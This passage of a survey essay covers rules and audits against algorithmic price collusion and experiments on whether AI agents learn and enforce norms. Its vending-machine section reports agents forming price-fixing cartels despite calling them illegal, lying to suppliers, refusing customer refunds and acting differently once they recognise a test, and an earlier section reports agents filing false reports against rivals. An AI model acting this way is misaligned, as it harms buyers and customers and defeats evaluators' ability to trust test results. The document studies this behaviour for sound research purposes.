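Hartline, Long and Zhang approach the problem from the other side, by defining what is *not* collusion. In their view, a seller is not colluding if it responds in nearly the best way to the conditions it faces. They measure how far a seller falls short of this by its "calibrated regret". To calculate it, an auditor goes through the seller's records one price at a time. For all the weeks in which the seller charged £60, for example, the auditor works out how much more it would have earned by charging some other price in exactly those weeks, with everyone else's conduct unchanged. In symbols, the calibrated regret over T weeks is

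max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ), xₜ) − u(pₜ, xₜ)]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in week t, xₜ describes how much the seller would have sold at each price that week, u is the seller's profit, and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another. The seller meets the definition of non-collusion if this quantity approaches zero as the weeks go by.

The same calculation works for quantities. A member of the cartel offered 30 boxes a week and earned £1,800, but could have earned £2,025 by offering 45, so its regret is £225 a week. An independent seller with a cost of £30 a box also offered 30, but could not have earned more by offering a different quantity, so its regret is zero. The audit classifies both sellers correctly without anyone having to find a message or a threat.

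Considering each price separately allows sellers to use what they know. Hotels in a business district may all raise their prices on Monday because demand is higher during the week, and this is not collusion. Considering each price separately also detects a trick that "external regret", a simpler measure, would miss. External regret compares a seller's earnings only with those from the best single price. Hartline, Long and Zhang imagine a seller who can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its external regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

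A seller can also pass this audit whatever its rivals do, and without handing over its code. But the audit needs a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports a theorem in which an auditor needs four times as many rounds to detect half as much regret.

The audit wrongly catches sellers who are merely bad at pricing. A dealer who sets a high price out of ignorance fails, because the data look the same as if the dealer had deliberately tried to raise a rival's price. The case for the audit is that sellers can easily obtain algorithms that pass it, so it is fair to expect them to use one. That is a reasonable standard for a large company, but perhaps harsh on a dealer who sets prices by hand.

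It can also miss colluders whose costs are uncertain. The auditor may know only a range for a seller's cost, and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using whichever cost in the range produces the lowest regret. For a cartel member who offers 30 boxes, the regret at an assumed cost of c pounds a box works out as (30 − c)²/4:

| Assumed cost per box | Weekly regret |
|---|---|
| £0 | £225 |
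| £10 | £100 |
| £20 | £25 |
| £30 | £0 |

The cartel fails the audit if the auditor knows that the boxes cost at most £10, but passes if, as far as the auditor knows, they might cost £30. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem in simulations. Programs that knew their true costs arrived at high prices and passed the audit when the auditor allowed for a wide enough range of costs. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market. US courts make comparable enquiries under the "rule of reason", which they apply to practices that are not illegal *per se*.

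### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that sellers can charge high prices while maximising their profits and making no threats. Economists who define collusion by rewards and punishments often assume that this is impossible.

The basic model has two sellers with no costs, who offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, in small steps. Buyers will pay up to 1 and always choose the cheaper seller. Competition would bring the price down to almost nothing. The first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average external regret approaches zero against any rival. The second seller then chooses its pricing strategy, knowing that the first is committed to this algorithm. The theorem is that both sellers earn a substantial share of a monopolist's profit, however small the price steps are, if the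 second seller does at least as well as it would by picking prices at random.

Random pricing itself shows how this happens:

1. Every day the second seller picks a price at random between 0 and 1. It never looks at the first seller's prices, so it can't threaten to punish anyone.
2. If the first seller charges p, it is the cheaper one with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it earns 1/4.
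3. A no-regret algorithm learns to charge about 1/2.
4. The second seller makes the sale on the half of all days when its price is below 1/2. Its average price on those days is 1/4, so it earns 1/8 overall.
5. Buyers therefore pay 3/8 on average, rather than almost nothing.

The second seller can do better by picking some prices more often than others. In numerical tests, the best fixed pattern led buyers to pay about 0.74 on average when the price steps were small.

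The first seller always shares in the gains. If the second seller earns c on average, it must charge at least c/2 on at least a fraction c/2 of the days. The first seller could therefore earn at least c²/8 by charging c/2 every day, and its no-regret algorithm does about as well as any fixed price.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that if the first seller's algorithm keeps its calibrated regret close to zero and the second uses the best fixed pattern, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. So both are maximising their profits and neither is making threats, but prices are still close to the monopoly level.

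*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) replies that this isn't collusion, which "fundamentally requires both players to be complicit", because the first seller is competing and only the second is not. Under the audit of Hartline, Long and Zhang, too, only the second seller fails, since prices would have been competitive if both had passed. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects who has broken the marketplace's norm. If the norm forbids collusion, perhaps nobody has, but if it forbids uncompetitive pricing, only the second seller has, even though it may have been picking prices at random.

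Newer theorems show more precisely which programs are safe. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that low external regret isn't enough, because some pairs of no-regret algorithms reach arbitrarily high prices. It also considers programs that learn to avoid any price that has done worse than some other price in nearly every round so far. In a market where the cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them, two such programs end up very close to the competitive price.

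These programs are safe because they are short-sighted. In the door-seal market, offering 30 boxes earns less than offering 45 in every week that the rival offers 30, so a short-sighted program stops offering 30. A program that plans ahead may accept the lower profit this week to avoid a price war. Nisan and Zerah compare this with the marshmallow test, in which children can have a second treat if they wait before eating the first. They expect that their guarantee will not cover sufficiently clever agents, which would include LLM agents that plan ahead.

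A regulator might try to stop programs from passing any information to one another, including through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that this would also restrict competitive learning. In their example, conditions favour one action in the first half of the rounds and another in the second half. A learner that adapts makes a profit, whereas no single action repeated in every round would have earned more than zero, so the pattern of the learner's choices reflects valuable information. They show that for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which good learners cannot avoid this. They accept that their worst-case examples may not be typical of real markets, so the result counts against a blanket ban but not against every restriction on information.

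### Four attempts to write the norm

A designer still has to give the marketplace's software a rule it can apply. The simplest kind forbids a specific action, such as offering 30 boxes when the price is £60. But 30 boxes is the right quantity to offer at that price for the sellers who pay £30 a box.

No rule about a single strategy can capture collusion, because collusion is a relation between the two sellers' strategies. For example, the designer might instead forbid the strategy "offer 30 boxes as long as both sellers have done so, and otherwise offer 40 for ever". Two sellers who both use this strategy collude. But a seller who uses it against a rival who offers 40 boxes every week will offer 30 in the first week and 40 from then on, which is how independent sellers behave.

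A group prohibition could forbid the pair of sellers to use certain combinations of strategies, just as deontic logic can address a norm to a group. But if two sellers separately decide to offer 30 boxes every week whatever happens, their records will be identical to those of the colluding pair. The two cases differ in how the sellers would react if one of them offered more, and in a successful cartel that may never happen.

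If the sellers handed over copies of their agents, an operator could test the copies by showing them a fictitious price cut. But neither seller could normally test the other's agent, so a seller would have no reliable way to know whether its strategy and the other's formed a forbidden pair. This is why Hartline, Long and Zhang insist that a seller must be able to comply regardless of what others do.

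If the norm is a social commitment in Singh's sense, each seller owes it to the buyers. The seller has to promise something within its own control, such as "I will have no dealings with my rival that affect my prices". But that promise would rule out useful cooperation, such as warning the rival about a dangerous batch of seals, because the price of the remaining seals rises when both sellers withdraw the batch.

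The designer could add an exception for safety warnings, but the sellers might then use a conversation about a recall to agree on next month's prices. *Institutional AI* lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem in preventing AI agents from colluding. The Sherman Act's wording similarly differs from its meaning. It condemns "every" contract in restraint of trade, but in 1911 the US Supreme Court held that it prohibits only unreasonable restraints, and a designer can't simply copy the word "unreasonable" into a program.

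The last option is to let a program learn the classification from cases people have already decided. This can't work if the records contain only prices and quantities, because the cartel and the independent sellers with high costs produce the same record but need different labels. Adding messages and costs would help. But courts have mostly convicted firms that communicated, so the program would probably learn to look for communication and miss silent collusion.

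The labels also change over time. As Hartline, Long and Zhang recount, US rulings in 1939 and 1946 found firms guilty of illegal collusion without any explicit agreement between them. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A program trained on rulings from both periods would get conflicting labels for similar cases, and would have no basis for predicting what courts will count as illegal in future.

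*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes changing the legal test again, from whether sellers communicated to whether someone orchestrated their algorithms or each seller set up its own competitively. Under this test, the programs that don't communicate might be legal or illegal depending on how their owners configured them. A classifier trained on earlier judgments would have little relevant data for telling which.

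### Would a workable proxy be enough?

One could reply that none of these attempts has to capture the norm exactly. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is easy to apply, and drivers know in advance whether they are complying. The legal requirement of an agreement already works in much the same way, since it replaces something courts can't observe with something they sometimes can. Harrington notes that competition law is mainly meant to deter collusion, and that firms are harder to deter if they can't predict which conduct will lead to a conviction. A clear but slightly wrong rule may therefore protect buyers better than an accurate one that nobody can apply.

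*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* lists what a workable regulation of pricing programs would need. Sellers must be free to use information and to optimise. Each seller must be able to comply on its own without excessive computation, and regulators must be able to check compliance from observable data, without the source code. The regret audit meets these conditions.

A test for collusion in a particular arrangement doesn't have to define collusion in general. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes one that Harrington designed for competitors who buy a pricing algorithm from the same outside company. If the firms have an unlawful agreement to adopt it, the algorithm's prices will be higher the more firms adopt it, and adopters will on average charge more than other firms. Authorities could combine the test with other evidence to prove a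 breach of Article 101.

This reply seems largely right for a marketplace operator. The two door-seal sellers buy from the same manufacturer, so the operator could ask for their invoices. If the invoices show that a box costs at most £10, sellers who each offer 30 boxes at £60 have a regret of at least £100 a week and fail the audit.

But every proxy gives sellers a reason to find ways round it. They could arrange for the manufacturer to invoice them at £30 a box and secretly refund most of it. The norm is supposed to protect buyers, so someone has to notice when a seller passes the audit but buyers still pay too much. The audit can't detect this, because the seller has met its criteria, but a buyer might notice if they see the same seal at half the price on another site.

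## Experiments on whether AI agents can learn and keep up a community's norms

A buyer who finds the same seal at half the price elsewhere may complain to the marketplace, but the seller's agent will change its behaviour only if it can learn from the complaint. An agent might obey stated norms but fail to infer unstated ones, or do both but never object when another agent breaks a norm. In 2026, several research groups tested these abilities in LLM agents.

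### Working out a hidden norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community of six to ten agents. The agents move around a grid that represents a place such as a café or clothing shop, where the newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a norm that nobody tells the newcomer about. It might require agents to leave by a particular door, queue in a zigzag or keep certain seats for a group with one colour of shirt. The researchers made the 50 norms they wrote arbitrary, like the silly rule in the berry experiments, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. An agent can always break the norm, but it then loses points and gets a red X that everyone can see.

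The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and keeps a written guess at the norm, which it can revise at every step. The researchers then freeze the guess and give the newcomer new errands on which the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means finishing both errands without violating the norm. Seven LLMs played the newcomer, including the large commercial models Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google).

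| Newcomer | Joint success, familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% |
| People (best attempt at each of 25 norms) | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

The errands themselves were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled once it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than obeying it. Opus 5 applied what it had learned fairly well in a layout it had never seen, scoring 51.3 per cent.

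The human score shows that people can learn these norms, but a typical person would probably score lower. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so there were about four attempts per norm, and the researchers counted only the best attempt at each norm.

Li and colleagues also tracked what led the models to improve their guesses. The models' own violations helped most, seeing another agent punished helped less, and seeing others comply hardly helped. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps it saw others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it dropped the guess only after one of its own moves received a red X. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

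The set-up may partly explain this, because the models could see only the last ten steps and a list of past violations. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so GPT-5.6 Sol could usually have seen around 30 counterexamples at a time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learner made much better use of other agents' compliance, but it was given a list of candidate rules, whereas an LLM has to think of the candidates itself.

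If sellers' agents learn in the same way, a new one would learn little from seeing established dealers turn down proposals to fix prices. It might have to collude and get caught before it learned the norm, and the operator might never catch it. Learning is also harder on a real marketplace than in the grid world, where the norm never changes and every violation brings an immediate, public penalty.

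Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. On new norms of the same general kind, its joint success on the two tasks rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more from this training.

### Copying a community's habits

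Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Weingast inspired many of the earlier simulations, co-authored the grid-world study and another in which a newcomer must follow a norm to get help. In the second study, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the newcomer and two established members debate difficult exam questions. They read one another's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning. But the established members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows their norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

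The newcomer did not learn the norm from a record of the last ten debates alone. Even Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, mostly failed to. The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model studies the members' messages and edits the newcomer's draft to fit. Compliance rose considerably, but it varied a lot with the kind of norm and the editing model.

Much of this improvement came from indiscriminate copying. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits unrelated to the norm, such as writing entirely in lower case. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

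Children copy pointless actions too, but they do it less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that take many words, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest editing model, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half, presumably because the copied habits used up the 200 words.

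GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in NormGym. The researchers took eight norms it had already mastered and gave all the other agents an extra, irrelevant habit. It never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The model may simply be better, but the feedback was also clearer. In NormGym, a red X appears right after the offending move, whereas "No response" could be a reaction to anything in a long message. People's sanctions are often just as vague. If dealers stop replying to a seller's agent, it might start copying their greetings and keep doing whatever offended them.

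An agent that only copies its group can also appear to have learned a norm. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents based on all fifteen models tested "do what they have watched their group do". They treated outsiders equally if their group had done so, and favoured outsiders if their group had. An agent can repeat a pattern without knowing which departures from it the group would punish, so this result need not contradict the grid-world finding that models learn little from watching others. On a site where every dealer charges a high price, such an agent might do the same, whether or not anyone there would object to a price cut.

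### Cooperation without a norm

Suppose three agents each put 8 of their 10 units into a common fund every round. The first gives 8 because the others do. The second gives 8 because agents who give less find it harder to get good partners. The third gives 8 because it thinks members ought to give that much. Although all three contribute the same amount, only the third treats giving less as incorrect.

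The agents behave differently when conditions change. If the others start giving only 3, the imitator does the same. The strategist stops giving once its gifts no longer affect who will play with it, for instance in the last round. The norm follower may also give less when the others do, as Bicchieri's account would predict, but it would regard the drop as wrong and might say so.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to tell such cases apart by asking agents about their expectations. Twelve agents in groups of four played 20 rounds of a version of Fehr and Gächter's contribution game without the punishment. After each round, every agent privately stated how much it thought members typically give and how much is socially acceptable. In some versions, the agents also talked before contributing, or rated one another, and the ratings influenced who played with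 whom.

Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10. Each agent saw its earlier answers when it next chose a contribution, so the questions influenced the behaviour they were supposed to explain. The agents' answers converged over the rounds, more closely about what members do than about what they should do. An agent that had given less than it considered acceptable tended to give more next time, by about a fifth of the shortfall. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect, and about a quarter of its answers gave no clear standard.

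The researchers also replaced four of the agents partway through with ones that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. When they did this at round 20, the difference between the new agents and the rest had almost disappeared five rounds later, but some of the difference remained when they did it at round 10. The pattern may have become more stable over time, though this was a mild test because the new agents could revise what they considered acceptable.

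This is some evidence that the agents acted on a shared standard, but the instructions had encouraged them to by stating that agents might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group". The models were also small and old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), so current agents may behave differently. The question about what is acceptable was also about the agent's own opinion, whereas Bicchieri's normative expectations are about what other people expect.

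There is also reason to doubt that agents act on the norms they endorse. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested three newer models, still fairly small, in games that they played only once. In one game, both players gain $3 if at least one of them does a job that costs $1.50. If both do it, they split the cost. The researchers told the model what percentage of the community thought it good to do the job. Suppose the model treats this percentage as the probability p that the other player will do it:

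- Doing the job earns 1.5 + 0.75p on average.
- Leaving it to the other player earns 3p on average.

The two are equal when p is two-thirds, and above that a selfish player should leave the job to the other. In the simplest version of the test, the models did stop cooperating at about 67 per cent. They apparently used the community's belief as a forecast they could exploit. When the prompt added that the user cared about conforming to the community and being consistent, as well as about money, cooperation generally rose with the percentage.

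Klingborg and colleagues also used a prisoner's dilemma, and in one version they asked the models to state publicly what others should do. With the longer prompt, the models endorsed cooperation when most of the community did, but almost never cooperated. They cooperated far more often when they weren't asked for a statement. The endorsement may have let them conform without having to cooperate. A seller's agent could similarly condemn price-fixing on the dealers' forum and keep fixing prices.

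### Punishing and reporting

An agent that helps to keep up a norm has to recognise violations and respond to them. Small models are bad at this. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through a set of classic experiments, including a contribution game with costly punishment. Punishment usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final-round contributions for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most for the models that spent most on punishment.

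*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found no gain from punishment. Models often punished the most conspicuous contributor at the start, before anyone had provoked them. Revenge could explain why the students in Athens punished generous people, but not why the models punished so early. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors instead, so punishing conspicuous contributors may be a weakness of smaller models. Results like these also depend on the wording of the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

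*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used a larger model and gave its agents competing interests. In three simulated settings, the agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots or fished the same lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Half the agents were well behaved. The others were either told to win at all costs or trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made them behave badly in other ways too.

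The simplest scheme removed any agent that another agent reported. Badly behaved agents exploited it by reporting innocent competitors, even when neither their training nor their instructions had mentioned false reporting. When the bad agents were the specially trained ones, the scheme removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings, but in the lake setting these agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fishing agent has a particular interest in stopping agents that overfish.

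Their explanation suggests that, on the spare-parts site, reports from buyers' agents deserve more trust than reports from sellers. A seller gains when the operator removes a rival, whether or not the rival has colluded. Buyers' agents are more like the fishing agents, because a cartel harms them directly.

Having a small language model check each report improved the results in every setting. But a false report cost the reporter nothing, so it could simply try again. Removing agents whose reports failed the check discouraged abuse, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The most reliable scheme gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

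reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of its reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets the severity. An agent starts at 2/3, and its reports trigger fewer checks as its reputation falls. If k is 3, one false report halves its reputation to 1/3, and it takes six valid reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports, it takes 18 valid ones. An agent therefore can't keep making false accusations by mixing them with true ones. But a false report never removes the agent that made it, so an honest mistake does limited damage. This scheme came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, though no scheme was best in all of them.

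The reputation score applies to the accusers as well as the accused, which is a simple version of what Rouse describes. But the checker applies norms that the designers wrote, and the agents have no say in whether its verdicts are fair. The experiment therefore shows how agents can help enforce somebody else's norms. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test agents that try to fool the checker, which is an obvious line of attack.

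### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People can read it but are not supposed to post. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of 148,000 agents there over about a month. During that time, agents flooded the site with "mbc-20" posts, machine-readable messages for trading a token. On 9 February these made up 96 per cent of all posts.

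The researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format). Some complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached. On the practice view, this kind of behaviour is evidence of a norm, because the agents criticised the flood in public without being asked to by an experimenter.

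However, people may have written or prompted many of the complaints, which weakens this evidence. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Agents on the site normally become active at fixed intervals, so Li used irregular timing as a sign of human involvement. Among agents with enough posts to classify, only 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, while 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced.

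An agent that wrote a complaint by itself may not have learned a norm from its community. Language models train on large amounts of human writing, in which complaints about spam are common, so the agent might have written the same complaint on its first day. The experiments with invented norms avoid this problem.

It is also unclear whether the complaints had any effect. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that Moltbook agents ignored community feedback and hardly adapted to the agents they dealt with. Feng and colleagues think agents do respond to upvotes, but they also found that about two-thirds of posts received no comments. Agents are not really holding one another to account if nobody answers an objection or changes course because of it.

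### Following, inferring and sustaining a norm

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, but this is limited support for written rules, because the norms in NormGym can be stated completely. They are about squares, doors and turns, and software can decide every case. Nobody has managed to write a complete statement of the norm against collusion. Where a norm's wording leaves a case open, an agent may have to learn from how others respond to one another, and the models were worst at this.

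None of these experiments tests whether LLM agents could sustain an unwritten norm by themselves. In the grid world, the established members follow a script, and in the debating community they know the norm from the start. Muralidharan's groups come closest, since LLM agents fill every role, but the researchers kept prompting them to think about what was acceptable. In a better test, LLM agents would establish a norm, and the researchers would then stop all such prompting and check whether newcomers learn the norm from the other agents' reactions. The test would also include some unfair accusations, to see whether anyone objects.

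The practice view doesn't require every member to have all three abilities. Many people follow their community's norms without ever rebuking anyone. The spare-parts site could probably manage with sellers' agents that only follow stated norms, as long as buyers, dealers and the operator notice violations, listen to excuses and settle new cases. If they all handed these jobs to agents of the same kind, there might be nobody left to notice when the written clause no longer protected buyers.

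## Experiments with pricing algorithms and AI sellers

Buyers need a norm against collusion only if sellers' programs would otherwise keep prices high. Economists first tested whether this happens using programs far simpler than LLM agents. These programs had no built-in knowledge of markets and learned to set prices by trial and error.

### Programs that learn from a table

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices against each other over and over, using a method known as Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. A cell holds the program's current estimate, Q, of what that action will earn in the long run. In the main experiment the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375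 cells. After each round, the program corrects one cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next row)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ is its discount factor. Suppose both door-seal programs charged £60 last week, and one program's cell for charging £60 again holds 15,000. It charges £60, earns £1,800 and returns to the same row, where 15,000 is still the highest entry. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the new value is 13,500 + 0.1 × (1,800 + 13,500) = 15,030. The program usually picks the price with the highest value in its row, but sometimes picks one at random to test other prices, and does so less often over time.

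To compare results across markets, Calvano and the others used a measure called the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula π is a firm's average profit once learning has settled, πN is its profit at the competitive benchmark, and πM is its profit under perfect collusion. If our two sellers each earned £1,750 a week, and would each earn £1,600 under competition and £1,800 under perfect collusion, their profit gain would be 75 per cent. In the experiment the profit gain averaged about 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

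The programs could not communicate. The researchers then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few rounds. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment, which would make it collusion even by Harrington's strict definition.

### Did the programs learn to punish?

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied simple learning programs that bought and sold stored electricity, and argued that apparent collusion could instead come from poor exploration. A program may try undercutting a few times early on, while its rival is still choosing prices mostly at random, and store a low value for it. Once the rival has settled on a high price, undercutting might be very profitable, but the program has almost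 stopped experimenting and never corrects the low value.

Later work partly supports them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learning programs settle on the same high price whatever the rival did last, with no punishment for price cuts. Under other conditions, they learn to answer any price cut with competitive pricing from then on.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) repeated Calvano et al.'s experiment and found the same high prices. Programs that had trained together also punished a forced price cut, as they had in the original experiment. But when the researchers stopped the programs from learning and tested them again, they found that the punishment would deter only price cuts that no profit-maximiser would choose. The programs kept prices high because they never tried the profitable price cuts.

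This matters for Harrington's proposal that officials feed a program market data and see what prices it sets. A program might respond to a test price cut by setting a low price, as a cartel member would, even if its punishments are too ineffective to sustain a cartel. Buyers overpay whether or not the punishments work, but the remedy may differ. Better exploration could lower prices if the programs just haven't learned enough, but it would do little against a pair that had learned to punish effectively.

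Q-learning may also matter little outside the laboratory. In one typical set-up of the original experiment, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if sellers changed prices every hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) therefore argues that live learning is impractical in real markets, although a firm could train a program in a simulation first. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

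### Sellers that already know what a price war is

An LLM agent doesn't need 850,000 rounds to learn about pricing, because its training data already includes a great deal about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave such agents a pricing task much like the one in the Q-learning experiment. In each round an agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote itself notes for later and chose a price. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann, which Stanford Computational Antitrust published, had a similar result.

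Small changes in wording substantially changed the prices that agents set. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that both told agents to maximise long-run profit. One added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Agents given this reminder charged less than the others, though still more than the competitive price. The researchers traced part of the difference to worries about price wars, which give an agent a reason not to cut its price.

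A seller who writes "keep this listing profitable and stay within the law" could therefore unintentionally end up with a higher price than one who writes "win customers from other sellers". An operator who read both instructions would see no reason to object to either.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, set up a market with two firms and two products. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm had the reverse costs. The firms chose quantities for 50 rounds and could not send each other messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 made the decisions. In all ten runs reported for these costs, each firm soon concentrated almost entirely on the product it could make for less.

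Even competing firms have reason to specialise somewhat here. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms made. If the firms set their output independently, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, and makes 60 units of it, each earns $1,800 a round.

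### Price agreements between vending machines

Agents that can write to one another sometimes explicitly agree on prices. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, simulated traders had an optional chat channel and the single goal of maximising profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to set price floors. One agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle."

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run a series of recent models in its Vending-Bench Arena, where they operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. In five games between Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude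 Fable 5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some of the invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in other business simulations, cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 broke the rule against price fixing even though it could state the rule. In one run it rejected price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An agent that can state a norm will therefore not necessarily follow it.

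A game in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 shows agents reproaching one another. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes what happened:

1. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed.
2. Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.
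3. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to the management, because undercutting was competition rather than fraud.
4. Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

The management was an email address that answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

Sol and Opus 5 treated a price cut as a wrong, as the sugar refiners did. It is less clear whether this amounts to a cartel norm, because the refiners mostly stopped cheating when confronted, whereas these agents seem to have complained mainly when it was in their interest.

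By September the results had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers, so avoiding price-fixing evidently did not make it honest in general.

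These results come from few games, and the set-up puts unusual pressure on the agents. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the company's work for Anthropic, quotes arena instructions that threaten underperforming agents with shutdown. Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were not real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026, reported that Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version of the test and recalled the paper about it. It interpreted supplier bankruptcies as traps and complaints as exam questions. An agent's refusal to collude in such a test might therefore show only how it behaves when it believes it is being assessed.

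### A governance graph for a market

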